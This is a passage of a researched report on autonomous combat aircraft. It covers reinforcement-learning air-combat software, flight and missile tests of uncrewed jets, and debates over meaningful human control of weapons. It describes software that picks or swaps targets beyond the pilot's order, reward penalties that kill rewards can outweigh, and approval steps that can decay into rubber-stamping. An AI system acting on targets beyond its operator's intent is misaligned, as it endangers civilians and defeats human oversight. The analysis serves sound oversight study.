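A fight with several opponents also requires a choice of target. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated close-range fights in two dimensions, with three aircraft on each side. About once a second, or sooner if something important happened, an upper policy ordered each aircraft either to escape or to attack one of the two nearest opponents. This team won 63.7 per cent of 1,000 fights and lost 16.2 per cent. Wins fell to 53.5 per cent in a variant where the upper policy could order an attack but the target was always the nearest opponent. Designers who want to win therefore have a reason to let the software choose targets. But more choice did not always help, as the team won only 48.2 per cent of fights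 when the upper policy had information on three opponents and could choose among them.

The same group's later paper, *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025), used a more realistic simulation, with three-dimensional flight and F-16s and A-4s armed only with cannon. The upper policy chose whether to attack, engage (get into a good position) or defend, and each choice lasted for at most 15 steps of the lower policy. The hierarchical team won 90 per cent of fights at three against three, 87 per cent at five against five and 83 per cent at ten against ten. This improved on the group's earlier *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (2023), which had reported trouble coordinating large teams. A single-level policy won none of its fights, but it also lacked the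 staged training and the practice against varied opponents that the hierarchical team received, so the difference can't be attributed to the hierarchy alone.

Sun and Tan's environment covers combat with guided missiles beyond visual range. Every 0.4 seconds, a policy chooses a change in heading, altitude and speed and decides whether to fire. A conventional flight controller, which works at much shorter intervals, turns the changes in heading, altitude and speed into movements of the controls.

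### "Protect the tanker" on its way down

Suppose the four uncrewed aircraft in the tanker case run software with the features of these published systems, and the pilot selects the tanker on the tablet and presses "protect". In the closest real test, in December 2025, a virtual F/A-18 directed two uncrewed Navy jets to defend patrol locations against simulated intruders. ASDNews' *Navy Demos AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* reports that the jets responded "according to their mission tasking", so it is unclear who matched each jet to an intruder.

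Through the interface, the pilot specifies what to protect and which aircraft should do it. Default settings determine how far out the protection extends, what counts as a threat and whether the aircraft may use weapons. If the default for "protect" allows attacks on any unidentified aircraft that closes on the tanker, pressing the button leaves the choice of targets to the software. The aircraft will behave the same way whether or not the pilot knows the setting, but only a pilot who knows it has delegated that choice.

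The order then reaches the upper policy. The pilot hasn't specified individual tracks, so the software infers which of them threaten the tanker, which matters most and which uncrewed aircraft should deal with it. In the two-dimensional system of Selmonaj and colleagues, one number sets both the behaviour and the target: 0 means escape, 1 means attack one opponent and 2 means attack the other. If the tablet shows only "attack" when it asks the pilot to confirm, the pilot also approves the software's choice of target without seeing it.

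Even if the pilot prevents this by marking track 2 and ordering an attack on it, the lower policy can still change the target. In the group's three-dimensional system, the lower policy receives data only about its own aircraft and the nearest enemy. If track 3 passes closer than track 2, the aircraft turns towards track 3. This happens because an engineer limited the data passed down, not because a program compared the two targets. The limit made sense, since extra data can disturb precise flying. Passing down the marked track would fix the problem, but someone would have to notice it first. The simulator also labels every opponent correctly as an enemy, whereas in the tanker case the "nearest enemy" could be the airliner.

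In Sun and Tan's default set-up, the policy decides to fire but doesn't choose the target. Separate logic picks a suitable weapon and an "eligible" target, meaning one that the aircraft is tracking and can shoot at, regardless of the rules of engagement. Sun and Tan chose this arrangement to simplify research, and their simulator also allows the target to be named explicitly. If a real aircraft used the simplified arrangement, a pilot who authorised "one shot" would leave the choice of target to the software.

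Flight autonomy, the lowest layer, receives a heading, a height and a speed, and works out how to reach them safely. It doesn't choose targets, but it can affect which target is chosen. If it breaks off a turn to avoid a collision, the aircraft may end up pointing at track 4, and the layers above may then select track 4 because it has become the easier shot.

DARPA lists target selection among the higher-level functions, but where it happens in these systems depends on the design. It can happen in the upper policy, in the data the lower policy receives, or in the weapon logic. To check that the pilot chooses the target, an air force has to trace the target's identity from the tablet to the missile and find every point where a program can substitute another target.

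### Limits on what the software may choose

Engineers can limit what a program does by training it or by blocking certain actions. A trained limit is a penalty in the reward, which other gains can outweigh. In their two-dimensional simulation, Selmonaj and colleagues gave each aircraft between 1 and 2 points for a kill and took away 5 for leaving the permitted area, so that two kills followed by an exit would still produce a net loss. Three high-scoring kills, however, would outweigh the penalty. They also tested an extra penalty for shooting down a friendly aircraft. It reduced such accidents but made the team more cautious and produced more draws, so they kept the original reward and accepted the risk, which is reasonable in a simulation, where nobody dies.

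Training each lower policy to respect a limit also doesn't guarantee that the whole system will. Pope and colleagues trained each lower policy to stay above a minimum altitude, but they gave the upper policy an altitude penalty too, because switching between safe behaviours in the wrong order could still take the aircraft too low. Similarly, the escape behaviour in the two-dimensional system was not rewarded for kills, but an aircraft ordered to escape could still fire and make them.

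A blocking limit uses a separate program, outside the learned policies, to check each command and refuse forbidden ones, much as Auto GCAS overrides a pilot who is about to hit the ground. This is a much better choice for anything that must never happen, because no expected reward can outweigh the limit. But the program can check only what it can measure, and that restriction applies to all the usual limits on an attack.

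A geographic limit is the easiest to enforce, since an aircraft can normally determine its position. The pilot might forbid attacks on anything more than 50 km from the tanker. This would keep the uncrewed aircraft from chasing fighters that turn away, but it would not protect an airliner that strays inside the circle. The circle also moves with the tanker and could extend over a border that the pilot never meant to cross. A no-fly zone for the aircraft does not by itself prevent attacks inside the zone, because the aircraft can fire a missile into it from outside.

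Limits on permitted target classes address the risk to the airliner more directly. The software might be allowed to attack only fighters, or only one model of fighter. But if the computer mistakes the airliner for a fighter, the limit won't prevent the attack. Even when the identification is correct, the permitted class includes fighters that are only testing reactions and damaged ones flying home, so the decision whether to attack a particular fighter still has to be made.

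Permission requests return the choice to the pilot at a set point, typically just before launch. They work best when the request names the track, shows the evidence for its identity and expires if either changes. Otherwise, the pilot may approve an attack on track 2 just before the computer swaps its label with the airliner's. The pilot also sees only the candidate the software proposes, not those it rejected. A request just before launch also doesn't control what the aircraft does earlier. If an uncrewed aircraft flies straight at the four tracks and points its radar at them while it waits for an answer, their crews may conclude they are under attack and shoot first.

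Asking the pilot for permission also takes time, and the four tracks could fire after 80 seconds. Wood and colleagues warn that as AI speeds up combat, the person may come to look like a bottleneck, which creates pressure to reduce human input. An air force could do that without removing the request, by changing what happens when the pilot doesn't answer from "hold fire" to "proceed".

A time limit makes an order lapse unless the pilot renews it. With a five-minute limit, an autonomous aircraft could not still be acting on "protect the tanker" ten minutes after a ceasefire. It could still act on the order for up to five minutes, and in that time another aircraft flying at 900 km/h covers 75 km. An aircraft that was far from the tanker when the pilot gave the order could therefore be inside the circle before the order expired. A shorter limit reduces this risk but makes the pilot renew the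 order more often, and each renewal is a real decision only if the pilot looks at the situation again.

An abort command stops an attack that has already begun. It requires a working link and a pilot who notices the mistake, and after launch it also depends on the missile. In one scenario simulated by Sun and Tan, an AIM-120 fired from 30 km away took 28 or 36 seconds to arrive, depending on how it steered. The pilot can abort that missile only until it switches to its own radar, though a later abort can still stop the next one.

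## What flight tests have shown

Combat software first flew in crewed fighters, where a pilot could take over, and has since flown in uncrewed aircraft that fire real missiles. The tests show that software can manoeuvre against another aircraft, follow it with a real sensor and carry out a broad order from a pilot. They show very little about whether software can choose the right target, mostly because the test planners chose the target in advance.

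### Software in crewed fighters

In the simulated AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, software beat a human pilot 5–0. DARPA and the US Air Force Test Pilot School then began flight tests with the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the school uses for experiments. In 2023, software in the X-62A fought crewed F-16s within visual range. The first of these dogfights took place less than a year after the team installed the software, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024).

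The team made 21 test flights and raised the risk in steps, from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose attacks in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from a collision. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the software at any moment but never had to during the dogfights.

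This is good evidence that learned software can fly hard and close to another aircraft without endangering it. It is weaker evidence that software fights better than people, because Kohler gives no score. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code as it went, so the clean safety record covers a series of versions, not one finished program. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said dogfighting was only "the problem to solve" so that the school could start testing such software in the air. Chinese researchers claimed a similar result in 2023 with small drones, one flown by software and the other by a person on the ground, but this is unverified.

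A European test followed in 2025, when the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, a program from the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter in exercises beyond visual range. Saab says Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and cued the pilot to fire, but the pilot kept control of the trigger.

In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced tests in which its software flew the X-62A to evade simulated missiles. Students at the Test Pilot School defined the scenario, which required split-second decisions at the limits of what the aircraft can do, according to Defence Industry Europe. The developers first trained many versions of the software in randomised simulations and flew only the best, according to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*. Pilots took off, handed control to the software with a tablet in the cockpit and stood by to take it back. The Aviationist's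 *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that this was the first time a Lockheed Martin program had directly controlled the X-62A, and that engineers corrected the code after feedback from the students.

Evading a missile is about the easiest combat task to justify handing over to software. The pilot has no time to discuss it, and the software doesn't decide whom to attack. A successful test supports automatic self-defence, just as Auto GCAS supports automatic recovery from a dive, but it does not support delegating an attack.

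The April 2026 tests, which the Air Force called HAVE HEAT, came closer to an attack. The X-62A carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that finds and tracks other aircraft by their heat, without emitting a radar signal. A real T-38, a two-seat training jet, acted as the enemy. In eight flights, the software used the pod's data to fly the X-62A into position to intercept 27 times, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Earlier tests had typically fed the software simulated target data so that engineers could work on one problem at a time, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. Real sensor data is noisy and full of gaps, so this was a significant step. A safety pilot was again aboard.

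Lockheed Martin reports 27 intercepts but not the number of attempts. If every attempt succeeded, and each was an independent trial with the same chance of failure, p, the probability of 27 successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁷, which stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 10.5 per cent. A true failure rate of one in ten would therefore be compatible with a perfect record. By the same standard, showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. This reading is generous, since repeated runs against the same kind of target on the same flight are not really independent.

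Within the kill chain, HAVE HEAT tested tracking and the manoeuvre that comes before a shot. The test team chose the T-38 as the target, and the software decided how to close on it. Published accounts mention no second aircraft that the software was supposed to leave alone, so they don't show whether it could tell a fighter from an airliner when either can appear as a hot spot on an infrared sensor.

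A second programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, ran on the same aircraft in the same month, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades*. Engineers installed a program from an outside supplier and tested protections meant to keep software within operator-set limits. These protections seem to be an in-flight version of the blocking limits that engineers put outside a learned program. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) does not specify the limits, so it is unclear whether they went beyond simple ones such as height and position.

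The X-62A is a one-off, and DARPA and the Air Force wanted to show that ordinary fighters could carry this kind of software too. In July 2026, software flew an F-16 from the regular fleet at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, under a project called VENOM. Engineers had connected an autonomy kit to the jet's controls and sensors without altering the jet's core software. The test pilot could switch between human and software control (Taylor, 2026, *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA*). The VENOM aircraft will next serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, which plans fights between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme at the time, said it was meant to answer hard questions about whether combat software can be trusted at those distances (Smith, 2026, *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in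 DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test*). Valpiani had commanded the Test Pilot School during the X-62A dogfights, so he was close to the evidence from them, and he did not think it had settled the matter.

### Pilots directing uncrewed aircraft

At Eglin, an Air Force test squadron uses two XQ-58s, small uncrewed jets, as stand-ins for CCA. Major Trent McMullen, an F-15 pilot with the squadron, described the work at a conference covered by Aerospace America. The team started with navigation and safety checks, then moved on to one-against-one intercepts beyond visual range, with programs that ranged from hand-written rules to policies trained by deep reinforcement learning. Most recently it flew two against two, with an F-15E and an F-16 working alongside two XQ-58s. In July 2025 the Air Force had reported an exercise in which pilots of those two fighter types each directed two XQ-58As.

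The two-against-two test mainly examined how much one pilot can keep track of, and it produced recommendations on how a cockpit display should show the software's current and planned actions. McMullen said that writing the combat programs had been easier than connecting them to old hardware and data links that were not designed for autonomy.

His team requires every program, including those trained by deep reinforcement learning, to request permission before it takes a simulated shot. At the same conference, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger, who helps run the Air Force's work on such aircraft, said that software may help identify threats and recommend an attack, but an operator confirms that the target is hostile and authorises the weapon's release. He said the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires this, though the directive's wording is looser.

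The squadron's practice shows that engineers can add a permission step to learned software and fly with it. Aerospace America does not report how many requests pilots received, how many they refused or how many they should have refused. If every simulated target in a test is a proper target, a pilot who approves every request without looking gets a perfect score. McMullen wants testers to be able to ask a learned program why it made a decision, as they would ask a pilot in a debrief, but he says this can be very hard.

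Tests with the actual CCA prototypes have focused on whether the aircraft and the software work together. In February 2026 a YFQ-44A flew to its test area under flight autonomy, then carried out a series of planned tasks under Shield AI's Hivemind. Anduril's own mission software then took control and repeated the tasks on the same sortie. The flight showed that two suppliers' programs could take turns on one aircraft. It was also a good opportunity to compare how the programs carried out identical orders, which would matter to a pilot working with both, but Anduril's chief engineer for the aircraft spoke only of the success of the open architecture.

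In an October 2026 flight, an F-22 pilot gave broad instructions to a YFQ-44A. This was a further step because the orders came from a fighter cockpit, though the pilot directed only one uncrewed aircraft. Executive Gov does not give the wording of the orders, so it is unclear whether the pilot or the software chose any simulated targets.

In Australia, the person giving orders to drones has sat in a larger aircraft, the E-7A Wedgetail. It carries a big radar and a crew of operators who manage air battles, so nobody has to fly a fighter and direct a drone at the same time. In one demonstration, a single operator aboard an E-7A controlled two of Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bats for a mission against an airborne target, according to Kadidal, in *Ghost Bat works with Wedgetail to destroy airborne target*. A Boeing executive later said a third, virtual MQ-28 had taken part in such work.

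### Missile shots

At least four types of uncrewed combat aircraft have fired air-to-air missiles since November 2025. Turkey's Kızılelma was the first, destroying a target drone with a Turkish radar-guided missile, as TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* notes. The MQ-28 followed on 8 December 2025, the YFQ-44A in July 2026 and the YFQ-42A in November 2026.

The Australian shot is the best documented. Boeing (2025) describes it in four steps:

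1. The MQ-28, an E-7A and an F/A-18F Super Hornet, a crewed fighter, took off from separate places.
2. An operator in the E-7A took charge of the MQ-28 and oversaw the engagement.
3. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the MQ-28, identified and tracked the target, and shared the data with the other two aircraft.
4. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired an AIM-120, which destroyed the target.

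The Australian Department of Defence (2025) confirms that the MQ-28 fired a missile at a jet-powered target drone while acting as wingman to the E-7A. The account of who authorised the shot comes from Boeing, which makes the aircraft and wants to sell it.

Boeing says that the mission showed "autonomous end-to-end combat capabilities", but by its own account a crewed fighter identified the target and a person in another crewed aircraft approved the attack. The software flew the MQ-28 to a firing position and launched the missile. FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input* reports four human commands. The number alone is a poor measure of human control, because one command to attack a particular drone decides more than a dozen commands about height and heading would.

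The arrangement also split the human decisions between two crews. If the Super Hornet's crew had identified the wrong aircraft, the operator in the E-7A could have caught the mistake only by checking the identification against the E-7A's own radar or other evidence. Splitting decisions this way can protect against errors if each crew examines the evidence separately, but it only adds delay if the second crew relies on the first.

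The American shots tested less of the chain. The YFQ-42A, like the YFQ-44A before it, fired at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*). Before each launch, the Air Force had flown the aircraft with inert missiles to check its handling and its data link with the weapon. Rogoway reports that the Air Force also checked that the YFQ-42A carried out operators' commands precisely. That check provides direct evidence about whether the aircraft follows commands, but the Air Force has published no error rate.

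| Aircraft | Target | Who or what found the target | Who authorised the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kızılelma, November 2025 | Target drone, destroyed | Not covered by TWZ | Not covered by TWZ |
| MQ-28, December 2025 | Jet-powered target drone, destroyed | A crewed F/A-18F | An operator in an E-7A |
| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | Digital | Anduril's software, according to New Atlas | A human operator, on the ground according to New Atlas |
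| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | Digital | Not covered by Rogoway | Not covered by Rogoway |

Anduril described the YFQ-44A's shot as "beyond line of sight", according to Stassis. If that refers to the operator as well as the target, the order to fire must have travelled through a satellite or some other relay, and an enemy would try to jam that link. As far as the published accounts show, nobody tried to jam it during the test, which took place on a friendly range.

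These aircraft are also moving beyond air combat. Defense Daily's *In Recent Tests, MQ-28 Fires SDB, YFQ-42 Shoots AMRAAM From Internal Weapons* reports that an MQ-28 has released a Small Diameter Bomb, a guided weapon for ground targets, over a range in California. Civilians are far more common on the ground than in airspace where fighters meet, so an air force could not assume that controls good enough for air-to-air shots would be good enough for bombs.

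### Production and the promise on weapons release

In February 2026, when the prototypes began carrying inert missiles, the U.S. Air Force stated in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* that a human "retains authority over weapons release decisions" throughout development and testing. Read literally, this covers only the period before the aircraft enter service. The statement that accompanied the July shot, that CCA will not use weapons autonomously, has no time limit and is stronger. Both are statements of policy. A flight test can show that the aircraft waits for a command when set to do so, but not that a later commander will keep that setting.

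The Air Force ordered the aircraft before either type had fired a weapon. It awarded the production contracts in June 2026, four months ahead of schedule, and expects to buy more than 150 CCA by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in all, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The target of 500 by 2032 would therefore require much faster production in the early 2030s. Anduril's new Ohio factory is sized for up to 150 aircraft a year. The service requested about $2.37 billion for the programme for fiscal 2027, and Stassis reports that $1.37 billion of this was for research and development. Australia has committed about A$1.4 billion to making the MQ-28 operational, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025).

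Six companies hold contracts that allow the Air Force to buy their mission software over six years: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won funding for the first of two six-month competitions. The Air Force plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027, after which it can still buy from any of the six. The program that eventually interprets a pilot's order to protect a tanker may therefore not have flown in any of the 2026 tests, and if it did, it will probably have changed a good deal since.

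Under the contracts, U.S. Air Force officials will withhold some of the licence fee from a supplier whose software falls short of its users' needs, judged by operators' feedback and combat performance. This gives companies a reason to listen to pilots, but the behaviour it rewards depends on how performance is measured. If the measure is targets destroyed, a program that holds back when identification is doubtful will look worse than one that proposes a shot.

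Speed is a large part of the programme's appeal, and it affects how much testing is done beforehand. Colonel Alec Spencer directs the office that approves which weapons an aircraft may carry. He told the conference that when the need is urgent he would accept an 80 per cent solution where his staff used to seek 99.9 per cent, provided that engineers state the remaining risk clearly. He was talking about matters such as whether a missile separates cleanly from a wing, for which good models exist and the risk falls mainly on the aircraft carrying it. That standard would be much harder to defend for target identification, where the risk falls on whoever is in the targeted aircraft.

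### Target identification and the decision to attack

Range safety makes identification difficult to test with live weapons. Before anyone fires an AIM-120, the range staff clear the airspace and account for everything in it. The Air Force fired from the YFQ-44A in what it called secluded airspace. These sensible precautions remove the airliner, the friendly aircraft with a broken transponder and the swapped label, which make identification hard in the tanker case. Hitting the only drone over a desert range shows that the sensors, the link and the weapon work together, but not that the software would not have targeted a different aircraft.

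The published tests provide even less evidence about the decision whether to attack. In each live shot, the target was there to be fired at, so nobody had to judge whether a crew was lost, testing reactions or turning for home. Under any rules of engagement the testers may have written, firing was the only sensible choice. The permission requests at Eglin come closest to testing this decision, because a pilot could refuse them, but the account of them omits whether any pilot had a reason to.

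Results from one kind of software also generalize poorly to another. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to other types, and the same caution applies to successes. The X-62A tests covered learned programs that fly one aircraft against one opponent. A CCA's mission software has to interpret an order, divide work among several aircraft and recommend targets. A safe dogfight is no evidence that it does these things well.

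The Air Force may have run better tests in secret. Some better tests would not need live missiles. A test team could mix real aircraft with virtual ones, as Boeing did when it added a virtual MQ-28 to two real ones, and put a pilot through the tanker case repeatedly. Some of the tracks would be airliners, some would be friendly aircraft that failed to answer the radio challenge, and the computer would occasionally swap two labels. The team could then count how often the software proposed the wrong aircraft and how often the pilot caught the mistake before the 80 seconds ran out.

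It would be harder to score how well a pilot or program judges intent. The testers would have to decide in advance whether the four crews meant to attack and compare each judgment with that answer, but in a tense peace the crews themselves may not have decided yet.

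## What makes human control meaningful

Requiring a pilot's permission before an uncrewed aircraft fires may give the pilot very little real control. The pilot may not know what the target is, may have no time to find out, or may approve whatever proposal appears on the screen. Since 2013, campaigners, lawyers, philosophers and engineers have argued about what a person must know and do for an attack to count as that person's own. This standard is usually called meaningful human control.

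Two orders from the tanker case help compare these answers. With a *track order*, the pilot marks the four approaching tracks as hostile and tells the uncrewed aircraft to attack them. With an *area order*, the pilot tells the aircraft to attack any fighter of a certain model that comes within 50 km of the tanker.

### The first lists of conditions

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase in a 2013 paper on UK policy and called for control over individual attacks. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, summarise its three requirements:

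- **Information:** the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's effects and the reason for suggesting a particular target.
- **Action:** a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The track order can meet all three if the pilot's display shows why the software classified the tracks as hostile. The area order is also a positive step, but a pilot who gives it can't know why the software will pick a particular aircraft twenty minutes later.

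The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), another campaign group, proposed stricter standards in 2014. It wanted the commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate on the target, and a means of stopping the attack quickly. The tanker's pilot would not meet these standards with either order, because a radar display gives far less than full awareness and the four tracks may be able to shoot after 80 seconds, which leaves little time to deliberate.

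Horowitz and Scharre consider it unrealistic to require that people fully observe a target and be able to call off an attack after launch. They point out that soldiers have fired projectiles they couldn't call back at places they couldn't fully observe since at least the catapult. They looked at weapons that armed forces already use without much controversy and found three common features. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful. Design, testing and training give them effective control of the weapon.

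In their view, a fighter pilot who fires beyond visual range meets this standard, even though everything the pilot knows comes from sensors and computers. The track order therefore meets it too, as long as the pilot understands how the software behaves. The area order might also meet it, because the standard applies to the decision to use a weapon, not the choice of each target. At least 30 countries have automatic defences against missiles, rockets or aircraft, and Horowitz and Scharre accept that people control these by setting the rules, switching the system on and watching it. But a pilot could hardly know enough to be sure that an area order near an airliner route was lawful.

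Defining acceptable control by current practice keeps the standard practical. But if air forces got used to area orders, those orders would eventually meet the standard.

Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), list four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action with a chance to intervene; and accountability. They also argue that people must have control at the tactical level. Their argument starts from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions to spare civilians. Those precautions depend on facts about a particular place and time, so a person has to apply legal judgment to each attack, and orders from strategic or operational commanders can't replace that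 judgment. On their account, a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a new human order.

If they are right, an air force that keeps only the decisions at the strategic level of war has no meaningful control over its attacks. The track order meets their standard, but the area order does not, because fighters that arrive an hour apart are hardly part of one attack.

The word "attack" is the weak point, because in law an attack can cover several targets and has no fixed limits in time or space. An air force could call a whole afternoon's patrol one attack. Roff and Moyes anticipate this and want the requirement of human control to keep the word's meaning narrow. That is somewhat circular, because the requirement itself applies to each "attack". Still, their reasoning suggests a usable limit, which is that an attack should cover no more than the person ordering it can know about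 at the time.

### Levels of control at the moment of attack

Most of these lists apply one standard to every weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, think that is a mistake, and begin with what the person is there to do. The person must act as a fail-safe who prevents unlawful harm when the weapon goes wrong, must be someone a court could hold responsible, and must ensure that a moral agent, not a machine, makes the decisions about people's lives. How much control this takes depends on the weapon and the setting. They distinguish five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

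- **L1:** a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- **L2:** a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
- **L3:** a program selects a target and a person must approve it.
- **L4:** a program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can veto.
- **L5:** a program selects and attacks targets, guided only by goals that people set beforehand.

The default is L1 or L2. Lower levels of control need an exception agreed by states, written as an if-then rule about the mission, the place and the technology. One such rule might be that if a weapon only defends against objects and works in a predictable setting, L4 is enough.

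The track order meets the default. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a similar case, in which missiles fired in a salvo divide a particular line of enemy tanks among themselves, and attribute the choice of targets to the person who fired. The area order is L4 while the link works and L5 once it fails. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out L5 unless the limits on time and space are extremely tight.

The permission requests in the Eglin tests are L3. For targets with people inside, Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow L3 only in places where no civilians are present, such as deserts or the high seas, or for targets that people had already chosen during planning. The four tracks appeared without warning near an airliner route, so under their proposal a permission request would not be enough, and the pilot would have to see all the candidates and choose among them.

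Their earlier report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, allowed L4 for weapons that defend "human-occupied sites or vehicles". A crewed tanker is such a vehicle, so a supervised area order might have qualified. The 2021 article limits L4 to weapons that defend exclusively against objects, which excludes shooting at crewed fighters. The narrower rule is better because an air force could describe almost any escort mission as defence, whereas the report's own examples, such as Israel's Iron Dome, stop incoming shells and missiles.

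The area order also has a precedent in an early version of Britain's Brimstone missile, which searched for targets by itself inside a "kill box" that the operator had drawn. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser. The area order applies within a similar box, but one that moves with the tanker.

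### Control through design and organisation

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, neither of which requires anyone to press a button. *Tracking* requires the whole system of people, procedures and machines to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts relevant to those reasons. *Tracing* requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do, and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

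Even a track order can fail the tracking condition. If the pilot marks track 2 and the software turns towards track 3 because track 3 is nearer, the aircraft is responding to distance and not to the pilot's reason for attacking, even though the pilot pressed the button. An aircraft that has lost its link can still satisfy the condition if it holds fire when the evidence for a target's identity weakens, as its pilot would have wanted.

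The area order makes the aircraft respond to model and distance, while the pilot's actual reason is to stop enemy fighters from shooting down the tanker. In open war, both usually lead to the same targets, but they don't if a neutral country flies the same model or a damaged fighter crosses the circle on its way home. Tracing depends on who knew about the settings. It fails if the pilot didn't know that the default for "protect" allowed attacks on unidentified aircraft, and whoever chose that default never considered an airliner route.

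Testers could check for tracking by changing one morally relevant fact at a time in a simulation and seeing whether the aircraft's behaviour changes. The result would depend on whose reasons they used as the standard. A commander who wants the tanker to survive and a pilot who wants to avoid starting a war may disagree about whether to fire.

Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how armed forces choose and strike targets, argued in 2019 that people exercise control through the whole targeting process. Political leaders set aims, lawyers review targets, planners match weapons to them and crews carry out the mission. In a planned strike on a building, the pilot often doesn't choose the target or authorise the attack, so whether a pilot presses the button is a poor measure of human control.

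This describes planned strikes well. In the tanker case, others have written the rules of engagement and placed the escorts, but nobody has studied these four tracks. The process ends in a decision about them under the track order but not under the area order, however careful the earlier work. Amoroso and Tamburrini make the same objection to a Dutch government proposal that treated control at the planning stage as sufficient. They argue that such control works for targets planners know about in advance but helps little with those that turn up later.

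Steven Umbrello combined the two approaches in 2021 as two tiers of control. The upper tier is military planning, as Ekelhof describes it, and the lower tier is the weapon's design, which must meet the tracking and tracing conditions. He concludes that even a "fully" autonomous weapon can be under meaningful control if both tiers work. The area order could therefore meet his standard if planners had confined it to suitable airspace and the software responded properly to changes there.

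Two partial kinds of control don't automatically amount to meaningful control, though. Only the designer may know that the software drifts towards the nearest target, and only the planner may know that an airliner route runs past the tanker. Umbrello's combination works only if someone brings these facts together before the flight.

### Certifying the weapon

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that stress, time pressure and poor information make a person's last-minute decision a weak safeguard. One of her examples is a 1994 accident over northern Iraq in which people were in control by any of the usual tests. The pilots of two US F-15s mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing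 all 26 people on board. A controller on a US radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller who was talking to the F-15s didn't know.

Cummings wants certification in two layers. In the strategic layer, a person certifies that a target is legitimate and specifies under what conditions. In the design layer, engineers certify that the weapon can identify and attack such a target better than people would in similar circumstances, and that it respects the rules of engagement. By "strategic" she means choosing a target, which military doctrine would often call tactical.

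A Tomahawk cruise missile aimed at a well-mapped building passes her test. Attacks on moving targets failed it in 2019 because vision software misidentified ordinary vehicles in unusual positions. That evidence is old, and it may apply less to the tanker's escorts, which rely mainly on radar. But no flight test published by late 2026 compares how well software and pilots tell fighters from airliners, so neither order yet has the certificate she demands.

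If software did pass certification, Cummings thinks there would be an obligation to use it. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that a machine which is better on average may still make disastrous mistakes that a person would easily avoid, because machines and people tend to go wrong in different ways. Suppose certified software picks a wrong target once in 100 attacks, and a pilot who checks its choice catches four in five of those mistakes. Together they would attack a wrong target once in 500 attacks. This supports combining certification with human control when the pilot has time to check. When the pilot doesn't, Cummings's proposal has the advantage that someone has measured the software's error rate in advance.

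### Deciding before the fight

The best argument for dividing strategic from tactical decisions is that a person can make a moral decision in advance and a machine can then carry it out. If so, the pilot needn't be in the loop at the moment of firing. A person could decide calmly the day before, with a lawyer present, instead of during 80 seconds in a cockpit.

van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, put the principle this way: people make all moral decisions, and machines may carry them out but not make them. They give three naval examples. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people had made when it left the ship. A mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship by its sound has a less precise target. An uncrewed vessel with orders to neutralise anything it classifies as a threat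 has more freedom still. They draw no sharp line, and leave it to experts to judge whether a machine has real freedom to interpret its orders.

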